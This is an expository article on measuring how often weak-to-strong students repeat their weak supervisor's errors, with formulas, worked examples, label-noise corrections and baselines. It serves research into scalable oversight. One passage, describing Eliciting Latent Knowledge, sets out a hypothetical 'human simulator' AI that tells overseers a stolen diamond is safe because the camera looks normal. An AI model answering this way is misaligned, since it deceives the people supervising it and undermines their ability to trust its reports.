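# Student–supervisor agreement on items the supervisor gets wrong, as a measure of copied errors

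## Weak-to-strong experiments and the worry about copied errors

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a large language model (the strong student) on labels from a smaller, less capable one (the weak supervisor). Some of these labels are wrong, so the student may learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. One way to check is to count how often the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on test items the supervisor gets wrong.

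Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced both the experiment and this way of counting in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned about how people would supervise future models. Developers shape the behaviour of chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, human raters can't reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked for. They would then be weak supervisors of a stronger system. Nobody could study that situation directly in 2023, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

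There is some reason to expect the student to do better than its supervisor. A large pretrained model has probably already learned most of what a task like judging code requires, so the weak labels only have to make clear which task it should do. If that is enough, the student can get items right that the supervisor got wrong. This is called weak-to-strong generalization.

### Three training runs

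Each task needs three training runs. Burns and colleagues started all of them from base models in the GPT-4 family, meaning models with pretraining and no further training. These models share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, and their pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude, enough to pair a small supervisor with a much larger student.

In the first run, the researchers create the supervisor by finetuning a small model on half of the training data, using the ground-truth labels (the labels that came with the dataset). They then run this model on the other half, and its predictions become the weak labels. They split the data because models usually do better on items they have trained on, so a supervisor that labelled its own training items would look more accurate than it is. For the language datasets, they also keep items with the same question or premise in the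 same half.

In the second run, a larger model, the strong student, trains on the second half of the data with the supervisor's predictions as its labels. It never trains on the ground truth. The paper calls this naive finetuning when the training uses only ordinary cross-entropy.

The third run finetunes a fresh copy of the same large model on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy is the "strong ceiling", an estimate of how well the student could do if label quality did not limit it. This run is possible only because people can already label the tasks. In the situation that motivates the research, there would be no ground truth to train on and no way to list the items the supervisor gets wrong.

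The weak labels can be soft or hard. If the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.8 to "yes", the soft label is 0.8 and the hard label is "yes". Soft labels preserve the supervisor's uncertainty, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.55 influences the student much less in training than one with a probability of 0.95.

### The tasks

The experiments cover three families of task. The first consists of 22 public datasets for natural language processing (NLP), on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. All of them are converted into yes-or-no problems, for which the student outputs a probability that the answer is "yes". A multiple-choice question, for example, becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, to be judged correct or incorrect. "Yes" and "no" are equally common in the test sets, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The weak labels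 for these tasks are soft.

The second family is chess puzzles from the website lichess.org. The student reads the moves that led to a position and must write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student. These labels are hard, meaning each is the single move the supervisor rated most likely. The test set has another 5,000 puzzles.

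The third is reward modelling, on a private dataset that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two replies a human would prefer, and RLHF uses such a model to score answers during training. The student outputs a score for each reply, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that the second reply is better. The weak label is the supervisor's estimate of this probability, so it is soft. The ground truth is less objective than in chess because it is only the preference that a human labeller recorded, so a supervisor that is "wrong" about an item has disagreed with that labeller.

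### Performance gap recovered

To summarise the three runs in one number, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ground-truth-trained student's accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

The denominator is the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, and the numerator is the part of that gap the student closed. A PGR of 1 means that the student trained on weak labels did as well as it would have if trained on true ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. Values usually fall between 0 and 1 but can fall outside that range. For example, a student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

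In a side experiment on image classification in the same paper, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 40,000 photographs. The student was a simple classifier on top of a much better vision model called DINO. On 10,000 other photographs, AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student trained on AlexNet's labels 64.2%, and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. A student can have a higher PGR and still be less accurate. With a smaller version of DINO, the student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was 57.8% because its ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%.

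On the main tasks, naive finetuning left much of the gap open. On NLP tasks, the student recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst for reward modelling, where the PGR was roughly 10% and almost never above 20%.

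### Why a student might copy its supervisor's errors

An obvious suspect for the missing performance is the training objective itself. Take a yes-or-no item where the supervisor puts probability q on "yes" and the student puts f. The cross-entropy loss is

−[q log f + (1 − q) log(1 − f)]

and it is smallest when f equals q, whatever the true answer is. Say q is 0.8 and the correct answer is "no". A student that copies the supervisor and outputs 0.8 has a loss of about 0.50 (with natural logarithms). A student that leans the right way and outputs 0.2 has a loss of about 1.33. On this item the training pushes the student toward the error.

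The student that does best by this standard therefore reproduces the supervisor on every item. Its accuracy equals the supervisor's, so its PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome from naive finetuning in the limit of infinite training data. Real runs make only a few passes over limited data, so the student imitates the supervisor only partially, and the extent has to be measured.

A student can repeat a supervisor's errors on new items because those errors have a pattern. A small model's errors depend on the input. It might mark every film review that contains the word "not" as negative, and a student can learn this rule and apply it to reviews that neither model has seen. If labels were flipped at random instead, the student could memorise individual flips but would learn nothing that applies to new items.

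*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this concern before the experiments, using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what the vault's camera will show, and its developers also want it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers that humans gave after watching the video. Training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the AI's own model of the situation implies, or a "human simulator", which works out what a human would conclude from the same video and gives that answer. The two give the same answers as long as the humans can see what is going on. Their answers differ when a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the camera shows nothing unusual, because the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

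Neither kind of answering has an advantage in training if all the human labels are correct. When the humans mislabel something, the simulator has the lower loss because it predicts their wrong label. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside. They saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate bad labels, and thought the harder problem was that training might produce a human simulator even if every label were correct. Weak-to-strong experiments fall within the case they set aside, since the supervisor mislabels a good share of the student's training data by design.

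Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, mistakes included. Nobody pretrains a large model to predict a small model's output, which makes the small model an imperfect stand-in for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues say that imitation may therefore be less of a problem in their experiments than it will be later, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the same warning. So finding that a student copies few of a small model's errors is limited evidence that a future model would copy few of a human's.

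Later theoretical work has continued to focus on the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a 2024 framework in which the student surpasses its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and separate work in which the student's gain correlates with the "misfit" between the two models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that existing explanations attribute to the student: more capacity, heavier or different regularization (constraints that keep a model from fitting its labels too closely), and training that stops before the student has learned all the supervisor's errors.

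### Measuring agreement directly

PGR can't show whether copied errors explain a student's shortfall, because it is calculated only from overall accuracies. Suppose the supervisor gets 700 items right on a yes-or-no test of 1,000, the ground-truth-trained student gets 900, and two weakly supervised students get 800 each. Both weakly supervised students have a PGR of 0.5, regardless of which items each got wrong.

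The two students make 200 errors each. The first student's errors are all on items that the supervisor also got wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, it gave the supervisor's answer on 200 of the supervisor's 300 wrong items. The second student makes 100 errors on items the supervisor got wrong and another 100 on items the supervisor got right. Those last 100 can't be copied, since the supervisor's answers were correct. More likely, the second student learned the task poorly from noisy labels and makes mistakes on items it finds hard. Discouraging imitation might help the first student, while the second might need more data or cleaner labels.

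Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the fraction of test inputs on which student and supervisor make the same prediction. To do this, they had to save the supervisor's predictions on the test set as well as on the student's training half. Neither model trains on the test items, so a shared wrong answer there can't come from the student memorising a particular bad label. Either the student has learned a general pattern in the supervisor's errors, or the item is hard enough to mislead both models independently.

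For the NLP and reward modelling tasks, they then split agreement by whether the supervisor's answer matched the ground truth. (For chess, they plotted only agreement over all puzzles.) Agreement on items the supervisor gets right is mostly desirable, because the student is then right too. The measure relevant to copied errors is W, the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student also gives. In the example above, W is 67% for the first student and 33% for the second.

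## Defining the measure and deriving it from accuracies

Calculating W takes three answers for each test item: the ground-truth label, the supervisor's answer and the student's. Where a model outputs a probability, its answer is the option with more than half of it. In reward modelling, its answer is the reply with the higher score. Five shares then describe how the answers line up:

- p is the supervisor's accuracy, the share of all test items where its answer matches the ground truth.
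- s is the student's accuracy on the same items.
- A is overall agreement, the share of all test items where student and supervisor give the same answer.
- R is agreement on supervisor-right items. Of the items the supervisor gets right, it is the share where the student gives the same answer.
- W is the same share among the items the supervisor gets wrong.

All five come from held-out items. On the student's training items, the same count would partly measure memorised labels, because Burns and colleagues trained their NLP students for up to two passes over the data and their chess students for five.

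### Two possible answers

On yes-or-no tasks, the accuracies and overall agreement determine W and R. The formulas below follow arithmetically from the definitions and are not results from Burns and colleagues.

Student and supervisor can agree on an item the supervisor gets right or on one it gets wrong. Adding the two gives overall agreement:

A = pR + (1 − p)W

The student can also be right in two ways. It can agree with the supervisor when the supervisor is right, or disagree when the supervisor is wrong, since the only other answer is then the correct one. So

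s = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)

Subtracting the equation for s from the equation for A removes pR and leaves A − s = (1 − p)(2W − 1). Rearranged, this is

W = 1/2 + (A − s) / (2(1 − p))

Adding the equations instead removes W and gives

R = (A + s − (1 − p)) / (2p)

Take a test of 1,000 items on which the supervisor is 70% accurate, with R = 0.90 and W = 0.60. The items divide like this:

| | Student agrees with supervisor | Student disagrees |
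|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (700 items) | 630, both right | 70, the student makes a new error |
| Supervisor wrong (300 items) | 180, both wrong | 120, the student is right |

The student and supervisor agree on 630 + 180 = 810 items, so A = 0.81. The student is right on 630 + 120 = 750 items, so s = 0.75. The values of p, A and s alone are enough to calculate W = 0.5 + 0.06/0.60 = 0.60 and R = (0.81 + 0.75 − 0.30)/1.40 = 0.90.

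When each item has only two possible answers, the student and supervisor must give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so W is also the student's error rate on the items the supervisor gets wrong. It therefore counts copied and independent errors the same way. In this example, a W of 0.60 means the student got 60% of these items wrong.

The formula implies that W is above one half exactly when A is greater than s, that is, when the student matches the supervisor more often than it matches the truth. Burns and colleagues found that agreement fell below student accuracy in a few runs with an added loss term, and they describe those students as fitting the true concept better than they fit the labels they trained on.

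They also compare agreement with the supervisor's accuracy. For naive finetuning, A was often noticeably higher than p, and they take this as a sign that the student imitates some of the supervisor's errors. When A is higher than p, the models must share some errors, though not necessarily through imitation. Since R can't be more than 1, W must be at least (A − p)/(1 − p). In the worked example this minimum is 0.11/0.30, or about 37%, well below the actual 60%.

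### Errors corrected and errors introduced

The student's gain over its supervisor depends on both groups of items. Subtracting p from the formula for s gives

s − p = (1 − p)(1 − W) − p(1 − R)

The first term is the share of test items where the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, and the second is the share where the reverse is true. In the example they are 12% and 7%, for a gain of 5 points.

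A low W therefore doesn't guarantee a good student. The supervisor is usually right more often than it is wrong, so a small drop in R can cancel the accuracy gained from a large drop in W. For example, if the supervisor is 90% accurate and the student gets 2% of the supervisor's correct items wrong, the student loses 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. It then has to correct 18% of the supervisor's errors to match the supervisor's accuracy.

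Corrections and new errors together make up all the disagreement between the models, 19% of items in the example. The gain is this disagreement minus twice the new errors: 19% − 14% = 5%. Theoretical work on weak-to-strong training contains a statement of the same shape. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) credits Charikar and colleagues with a 2024 analysis that links the student's gain to its "misfit", meaning how far its predictions depart from the teacher's labels:

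student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The paper allows for measures of error other than a count of wrong answers. If error is the count of wrong answers on a two-answer task, the relation is an equality and ε, which is 0.14 in the example, is twice the share of new errors. Disagreement with the supervisor helps only to the extent that it occurs on items the supervisor gets wrong.

Overall agreement can't show where the disagreement falls unless the accuracies come with it. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), a follow-up to the original experiments, gives agreement of 0.90 to 0.87 across student sizes for its baseline method, and takes this as a sign that students mimic the supervisor, "potentially including its errors". Suppose that A is 0.87 on a two-answer test. With a supervisor at 70% and a student at 75%, W would be 0.70, which means that the student repeats most of the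 supervisor's errors. With a supervisor at 85% and a student at 87%, W would be 0.50. (These accuracies are invented to show the range.)

Values of W calculated from published figures are sensitive to rounding and reading errors. The formula divides A − s by 2(1 − p), so a one-point error in reading A − s off a graph changes W by about 1.7 points when the supervisor is 70% accurate and by 5 points when it is 90% accurate.

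Averages over datasets cause a different problem, because the formulas hold for one student, one supervisor and one test set. Burns and colleagues plot NLP accuracy as a median over 22 datasets. The median supervisor accuracy and the median student accuracy may come from different datasets, so combining them in the formula may not give the W of any dataset, or even the median W. Means are a little easier to interpret. For example, one dataset might have p = 0.6 and W = 0.7, and another of the same size p = 0.9 and W = 0.3. The average W is then 0.50, but the average accuracies and agreement give a W of 0.62. This is the correct W for the pooled items, and it is higher because the first dataset contains four in five of the items the supervisor gets wrong.

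### More than two answers

In chess, a student and its supervisor can both be wrong and still disagree. One puzzle from Burns and colleagues ends with White moving a rook to c1, and the correct reply is to capture the rook with Black's queen. If the supervisor retreats the queen instead and the student moves a pawn, both are wrong but their answers differ.

The student gives the supervisor's answer on a share W of the supervisor-wrong items, the correct answer on a share C, and a different wrong answer on a share D. The three shares add up to 1. The student's error rate on these items is W + D, so W is only part of it.

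The formula for A stays the same, but the one for s becomes

s = pR + (1 − p)C

With three unknowns (R, W and C) and only two equations, A, s and p no longer determine W. The two-answer formula would give W + D/2 instead of W.

For example, suppose a supervisor solves 40% of 5,000 puzzles, and the student gives the same move on 80% of those 2,000. Of the 3,000 puzzles the supervisor gets wrong, the student repeats its move on 600, finds the right one on 900 and plays something else on 1,500. W is then 20%, although the student fails 70% of these puzzles. Overall agreement is 44% and student accuracy is 50%. With the supervisor's accuracy of 40%, the two-answer formula gives a W of 45%, but if only these three figures were published, they would show only that W is between 7% and 45%. Burns and colleagues plot only overall agreement for chess, so their graphs give only enough information to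 place W for chess within a range like this, and calculating it requires the individual answers.

Research on whether language models make the same mistakes has produced several similar measures, and they are easy to confuse with W. One of them counts only items that both models get wrong and asks how often the wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the matching wrong answers by all cases in which at least one model is wrong. The numerator is always the same, but the results can be far apart:

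| Matching wrong answers as a share of | Yes-or-no example | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| items the supervisor gets wrong (W) | 180 of 300, 60% | 600 of 3,000, 20% |
| items both models get wrong | 180 of 180, 100% | 600 of 2,100, 29% |
| items at least one model gets wrong | 180 of 370, 49% | 600 of 3,400, 18% |

The both-wrong version is useless on yes-or-no tasks, where it is always 100%. It is more informative when there are many options, but models often pick the same wrong answer even when neither supervised the other's training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a regression on 2,485 pairs of models from the HELM leaderboard to estimate the rate at about 60% for models from different companies. The rate was about 24% when the denominator included items that only one of the two got wrong. On a multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian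 Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A tempting wrong option can attract many models, so a match is weaker evidence of copying than the number of options suggests.

Burns and colleagues turned the multiple-choice datasets in the weak-to-strong experiments into yes-or-no items, so the two-answer formulas apply and the three-way split does not arise. The conversion changes what W counts, because a shared error now means that both models misjudged the same candidate answer, either by accepting a wrong one or by rejecting the right one. The models might still have chosen different options if they had seen the whole question.

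### Borderline predictions and small samples

A supervisor's answer counts as an error when it puts a probability above 0.5 on the wrong answer, so 0.51 is an error and 0.49 is not. Retraining the supervisor with a different random seed could easily move such an item from one group to the other. The same threshold applies to the student, so student and supervisor predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 count as full disagreement, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as full agreement.

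Borderline items are overrepresented among the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so answers given with 60% confidence were right about 60% of the time. Suppose a supervisor is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Its confidence is then below 60% on 20% of all items, 15% of the items it gets right, and 36% of the items it gets wrong. More than a third of W would therefore depend on items where the supervisor was close to guessing.

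A researcher can report W separately for confident errors, which soft labels teach most strongly, but this leaves a smaller sample. For the supervisor just described, only 16% of the errors have a confidence above 80%, which is 40 errors on a test of 1,000 items.

Even the full set of supervisor errors can be too small to estimate W precisely. If the n supervisor-wrong items are independent, the standard error of W is √(W(1 − W)/n). For W = 0.60 and 300 items, it is 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 54% to 66%. A supervisor with 90% accuracy gets only 100 of 1,000 items wrong, which widens the interval to about 50% to 70%. Audits of agreement between models can also have too few errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would produce. One of its comparisons had only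 12 items that both models got wrong, and the result was not statistically significant. At a rate of 60%, 12 items give a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Comparing two students of the same supervisor takes fewer items than these intervals suggest, because both students answer the same questions. For example, if the students differ on 30 of 300 supervisor-wrong items, with the first repeating the supervisor's error on 24 of those and the second on the other 6, their values of W differ by 6 points. Treating the students as two separate samples gives this difference a standard error of 4 points, which makes it hard to distinguish from noise. The standard error is only 1.8 points when calculated from the 30 items where the students differ.

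The converted multiple-choice items raise the standard error, because two items from the same question aren't independent. If every supervisor-wrong item came in such a pair, and the student always repeated both errors or neither, 300 items would carry as much information as 150, and the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to 4. Resampling whole questions instead of single items gives a more accurate interval. None of these figures include the variation between training runs, which takes repeated runs to measure.

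### Errors in the ground truth

The label can also be wrong. If the supervisor correctly answers a mislabelled item, the item counts as a supervisor error, and a student that also answers correctly appears to have copied a mistake.

A small number of label errors can have a large effect because they collect among the supervisor's apparent errors. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, that they fall on items at random, and that either answer is equally likely to be mislabelled. Let q be the supervisor's true accuracy. Its answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

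p = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q)

which gives q = (p − 0.05)/0.90. For a measured accuracy of 70%, q is 72.2%. On 1,000 items the supervisor really gets 722 right, and 5% of those, about 36, have a wrong label. It also makes 278 real errors, of which 14 happen to match a wrong label and count as correct. That leaves 264 real errors and 36 false ones, so 12% of the 300 supervisor-wrong items are mislabelled.

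At a measured accuracy of 90%, q is 94.4%. The same steps give 47 mislabelled items and 53 real errors, so the supervisor was actually right on nearly half of the supervisor-wrong group. The number of mislabelled items is about the same in both cases, but they make up a larger share of the group here because the more accurate supervisor makes far fewer real errors.

This raises W. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a student that repeats 40% of the supervisor's real errors and agrees with 95% of its truly correct answers would have a measured W of 47% for the 70% supervisor and 66% for the 90% supervisor. In the 90% case, about two thirds of the apparent copied errors would be correct answers. R barely changes, because mislabelled items are at most 2% of the supervisor-right group in either case.

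An error rate of 5% is realistic for at least one of the 22 datasets. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked 160 items from PAWS, a dataset about whether two sentences are paraphrases. A group of language models relabelled the items and disagreed with the original labels on 22.5% of them. Two experts then judged the disputed items without seeing either label. They found label errors in 6.2% of the 160 items, which gave an estimated lower bound of 3.0% for the whole dataset. The experts didn't check items where the models agreed with the original label, so they would have missed any errors there.

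Putting these rates into the calculation gives the following shares of mislabelled items among the supervisor's apparent errors:

| Share of all labels that are wrong | Measured supervisor accuracy 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (lower bound for PAWS) | 7% | 12% | 28% |
| 5% | 12% | 21% | 47% |
| 6.2% (the PAWS sample) | 15% | 26% | 59% |

Evidence on the other datasets is less direct, since it mostly concerns the quality of the questions. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), people rated how plausible each answer was for 125 questions from Social IQa, a dataset about everyday social situations. The official answers had a mean rating of 3.86 and the top-rated answers 3.98, so the official answer wasn't always the one people found most plausible. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found grammar problems or typos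 in 30.9% of prompts and 24.1% of correct answers in HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a text. Two models might both reject a correct answer because it is badly written.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) covers nine benchmarks, including the science questions of OpenBookQA. It flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across many models, such as questions that stronger models tend to miss and weaker ones tend to get right. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions, but this figure doesn't indicate how common flaws are among all the questions.

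Assuming that label errors are random probably overstates the problem on some datasets. The weak supervisor trains on ground-truth labels from the same dataset, so it can learn a mistake that the annotators made consistently. It then agrees with the wrong label, and the item is counted among those the supervisor got right.

Image data gives some idea of how much this matters. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used human relabellings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to find the share of wrong labels among the images that a classifier gets wrong. The calculation is

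θ = πc/f

where π is the share of all labels that are wrong, c is the share of mislabelled images that the classifier misses, f is the share of all images it misses, and θ is the result. The 12% and 47% above come from the same formula, with c equal to q and f equal to 1 − p. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. One classifier, ResNet-50, missed about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. These numbers imply that c is a little over 60%. With 1,000 possible classes, a classifier would hardly ever match a random wrong label, and c would be close to 100%. So ResNet-50 seems to have reproduced a good part of the dataset's labelling mistakes, and the share of bad labels among its errors still came out at two and a half times the overall share.

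The share of wrong labels is higher among items that several models all get wrong. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. W counts only items that both the student and the supervisor get wrong, so the share of wrong labels is likely to be higher among these items than among all the supervisor's errors.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the label, how often the label is wrong varies widely between studies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the official answer was different. For six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. *From Small to Large* (2026) looked at 94 medical questions that twelve models all missed and on which at least eight of them agreed. Another language model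 reviewed the questions and upheld objections to 59 of the official answers, but no clinician had checked them yet. In *Physics* (2025), two models from the Qwen family gave the same answer against the official one in 168 cases. Reviewers checked 157 of these and confirmed errors in only 6 official answers, or about 4%. That dataset had already been audited once. The physics case is closer to a student and supervisor because it involves two related models rather than a large group.

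The best remedy is to have people relabel all the supervisor-wrong items, 300 out of 1,000 in the worked example, without seeing the old label or either model's answer. Checking only the 180 shared errors and removing the mislabelled ones would automatically lower W, because mislabelled items among the other 120 would remain. Relabelling also has errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its new labels for a set of mathematics questions with those of an earlier expert audit. The labels matched on 99 of 100 shared questions, and on the remaining question an expert had replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

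Relabelling would be less conclusive for reward modelling, because each label is one person's preference. Suppose 20% of the recorded preferences go against what most people would choose, and the supervisor's measured accuracy is 65%. Under the same random-error assumption, 43% of its apparent errors would match the majority preference.

### Comparing supervisors

Each supervisor has its own set of wrong items, so W can change between supervisors even if the student's answers don't. Suppose that on a yes-or-no test of 1,000 items, a small supervisor gets 400 wrong and a larger one gets 200 wrong, all among those 400. The student gets 100 of the 200 items that both supervisors miss wrong, along with 20 of the 200 that only the small one misses. W is then 120 out of 400, or 30%, against the small supervisor, and 100 out of 200, or 50%, against the larger one.

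The student is the same in both calculations. A better supervisor tends to fail only on harder items, which the student is also more likely to miss. Label errors add to the effect because they make up a larger share of the items an accurate supervisor gets wrong. Similarly, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, pairs of more accurate models gave the same answer more often when both were wrong.

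For this reason, a rise in W from one supervisor to another isn't evidence that the student copies more. Students that differ in size or training method are easier to compare if they share a supervisor and a test set, because W then covers the same items for all of them. To compare supervisors, one can calculate W only on items that all of them get wrong. This keeps the items fixed but leaves fewer of them, and it probably increases the share with bad labels. In Guo's data, the share of images with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34 each time the remaining set was halved by requiring that another model also fail.

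## What agreement to expect without copying

W includes both copied errors and errors that both models make because an item is hard. To estimate how much copying adds to W, a researcher needs a reference value, the W of a student that learned nothing from the supervisor's mistakes. Several values could serve, and they differ in what they assume about such a student.

### Guessing and independent errors

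The simplest reference is a student that guesses at random. With K possible answers, it matches the supervisor's wrong answer 1/K of the time, or 1/2 on a yes-or-no task. This accounts only for matches due to the small number of possible answers. Agreement can fall below this rate, since a student that knows the task should reject most of the supervisor's wrong answers. In the worked example, the student has W = 0.60, so it is right on 120 of the 300 items the supervisor gets wrong, while random guessing would be right on about 150.

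A student that has learned nothing can also have a W far from 1/2 if it favours one answer. Suppose 200 of the supervisor's 300 errors are "yes" answers. A student that always answers "yes" then has a W of 67%.

A more informative reference uses the student's actual accuracy but assumes that its errors are independent of the supervisor's. The student's error rate on items the supervisor gets wrong then equals its overall error rate, so W = 1 − s. For the student with 75% accuracy, the expected W is 0.25, and the observed W is 0.35 higher.

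With K answer options, the student matches a supervisor's error only if it is also wrong and chooses the same wrong option. If the student's errors spread evenly over the wrong options, W = (1 − s)/(K − 1), which is about 8% for a student with 75% accuracy and four options. But errors rarely spread evenly. If the student's wrong answers matched the supervisor's 60% of the time, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* estimated for models from different companies, the expected W would be 15%.

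Assuming independent errors corrects for accuracy but treats all items as equally hard. Suppose half of a yes-or-no test is easy and half is hard. The supervisor gets 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right, while a student gets 98% of the easy items and 71% of the hard ones right. Within each half, their errors are independent. On a test of 1,000 items, the supervisor gets 50 easy items and 250 hard ones wrong. Of those, the student also misses about 1 easy item and 72 or 73 hard ones. The student's W is therefore about 25%, although its overall error rate is 15.5% and it copied nothing. Real tests have many more than two levels of difficulty.

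### A student trained on the ground truth

A better reference is a student that finds the same items hard but never saw a weak label. Weak-to-strong experiments already include one, because calculating PGR requires a copy of the student model trained on ground-truth labels. Its answers can be compared with the supervisor's in the same way. The difference between the two students is the excess agreement:

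excess agreement = W of the weakly supervised student − W of the ground-truth-trained student of the same size

Suppose that in the worked example the ground-truth-trained student has R = 0.95 and W = 0.40. It agrees with the supervisor on 665 of the 700 items the supervisor gets right and on 120 of the 300 it gets wrong. The student is right on 665 + 180 = 845 of the 1,000 items, so s = 0.845. Excess agreement is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 60 of the 300 items.

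| Reference student | Its W | Observed W (0.60) minus reference | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.10 | The small number of possible answers |
| Makes errors independently of the supervisor | 0.25 | 0.35 | The student's accuracy |
| Trained on the ground truth | 0.40 | 0.20 | Items that are hard for both models, and wrong ground-truth labels |

Even the student trained on ground truth repeats the supervisor's errors 24.5 percentage points more often than the 1 − 0.845 = 0.155 that independence would predict. It can't have learned these errors from the supervisor's labels, so a large part of the 0.35 in the table could be due to shared difficulty.

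Errors in the ground truth also mostly cancel. If the supervisor correctly answers a mislabelled item, both students will usually answer it correctly too, so the item adds about the same amount to each W.

The comparison takes little extra work, because the ground-truth-trained student already exists and the researcher only has to save its test answers. It is cleanest if both students train on the same items for the same number of steps, so that only the labels differ. Excess agreement is a net figure. In the example, the weakly supervised student might miss 70 supervisor-wrong items that the other student gets right, and get 10 right that the other misses. The difference of 60 items has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval for excess agreement runs from roughly 15% to 25%. This interval does not account for variation between training runs.

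### The argument from overall agreement

Burns and colleagues did not use this reference when they inferred copying from overall agreement. An A higher than p, they wrote, "indicates that the student is imitating some of the supervisor's errors." With the missing step filled in, the argument is:

1. A student that had learned the task perfectly would agree with the supervisor only where the supervisor is right, so A would equal p.
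2. In the experiments, A is often higher than p.
3. The student must therefore give the supervisor's answer on some items the supervisor gets wrong.
4. The student learned those wrong answers from the supervisor's labels.

The first three steps are correct, and step 3 follows from arithmetic alone, but step 4 doesn't follow from them. In the example, the student trained on ground truth never saw a weak label, yet it agrees with the supervisor on 665 + 120 = 785 items. Its A is therefore 0.785, which is also higher than the supervisor's accuracy of 0.70.

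Rearranging the formula for A shows what the comparison with p measures:

A − p = (1 − p)W − p(1 − R)

The first term is the share of items where the student repeats the supervisor's error, and the second is the share where the student is wrong and the supervisor is right. On a yes-or-no task, A is therefore higher than p whenever more than half of the student's errors fall on items the supervisor gets wrong. The weakly supervised student made 180 of its 250 errors on such items, and the student trained on ground truth made 120 of its 155 errors on them.

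The argument does rule out independent errors. If the supervisor is right more than half the time, random student errors would fall mostly on items the supervisor gets right, and A would be lower than p. But A can exceed p just because both models find the same items hard. In the extreme case, difficulty alone determines which items each model gets right, so the stronger model misses only items that the weaker one also misses. The student trained on ground truth would then have an A of 0.855, higher than the 0.81 of the student trained on weak labels.

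Burns and colleagues had the models they needed to check this, since their accuracy graphs include a curve for students trained on ground truth. But the agreement graphs in the 2024 conference version of the paper show only students trained on weak labels. The same is true of the main agreement graph in the 2023 version, whose caption lists only naive finetuning and the auxiliary confidence loss.

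Published figures from another experiment give a rough idea of where such a curve might lie. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the NLP datasets from the original experiments, for 180 runs in total. The students trained with a confidence-weighted loss and not naively. Average accuracies were as follows:

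| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on ground truth | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also had everything the supervisor knows | 89.2% |

The last row appears to be the share of items that at least one of the supervisor and the ground-truth-trained student gets right. If so, both are wrong on 10.8% of items. The supervisor is wrong on 20.8%, so the student's W is about 52%, compared with about 14% if their errors were independent. On another 2.9% of items, only the student is wrong, so its overall agreement with the supervisor is about 87%, well above the supervisor's accuracy of 79%. These numbers are approximate because they come from averages over datasets, but they suggest that a real student can pass the test in step 2 by a wide margin without having seen a weak label.

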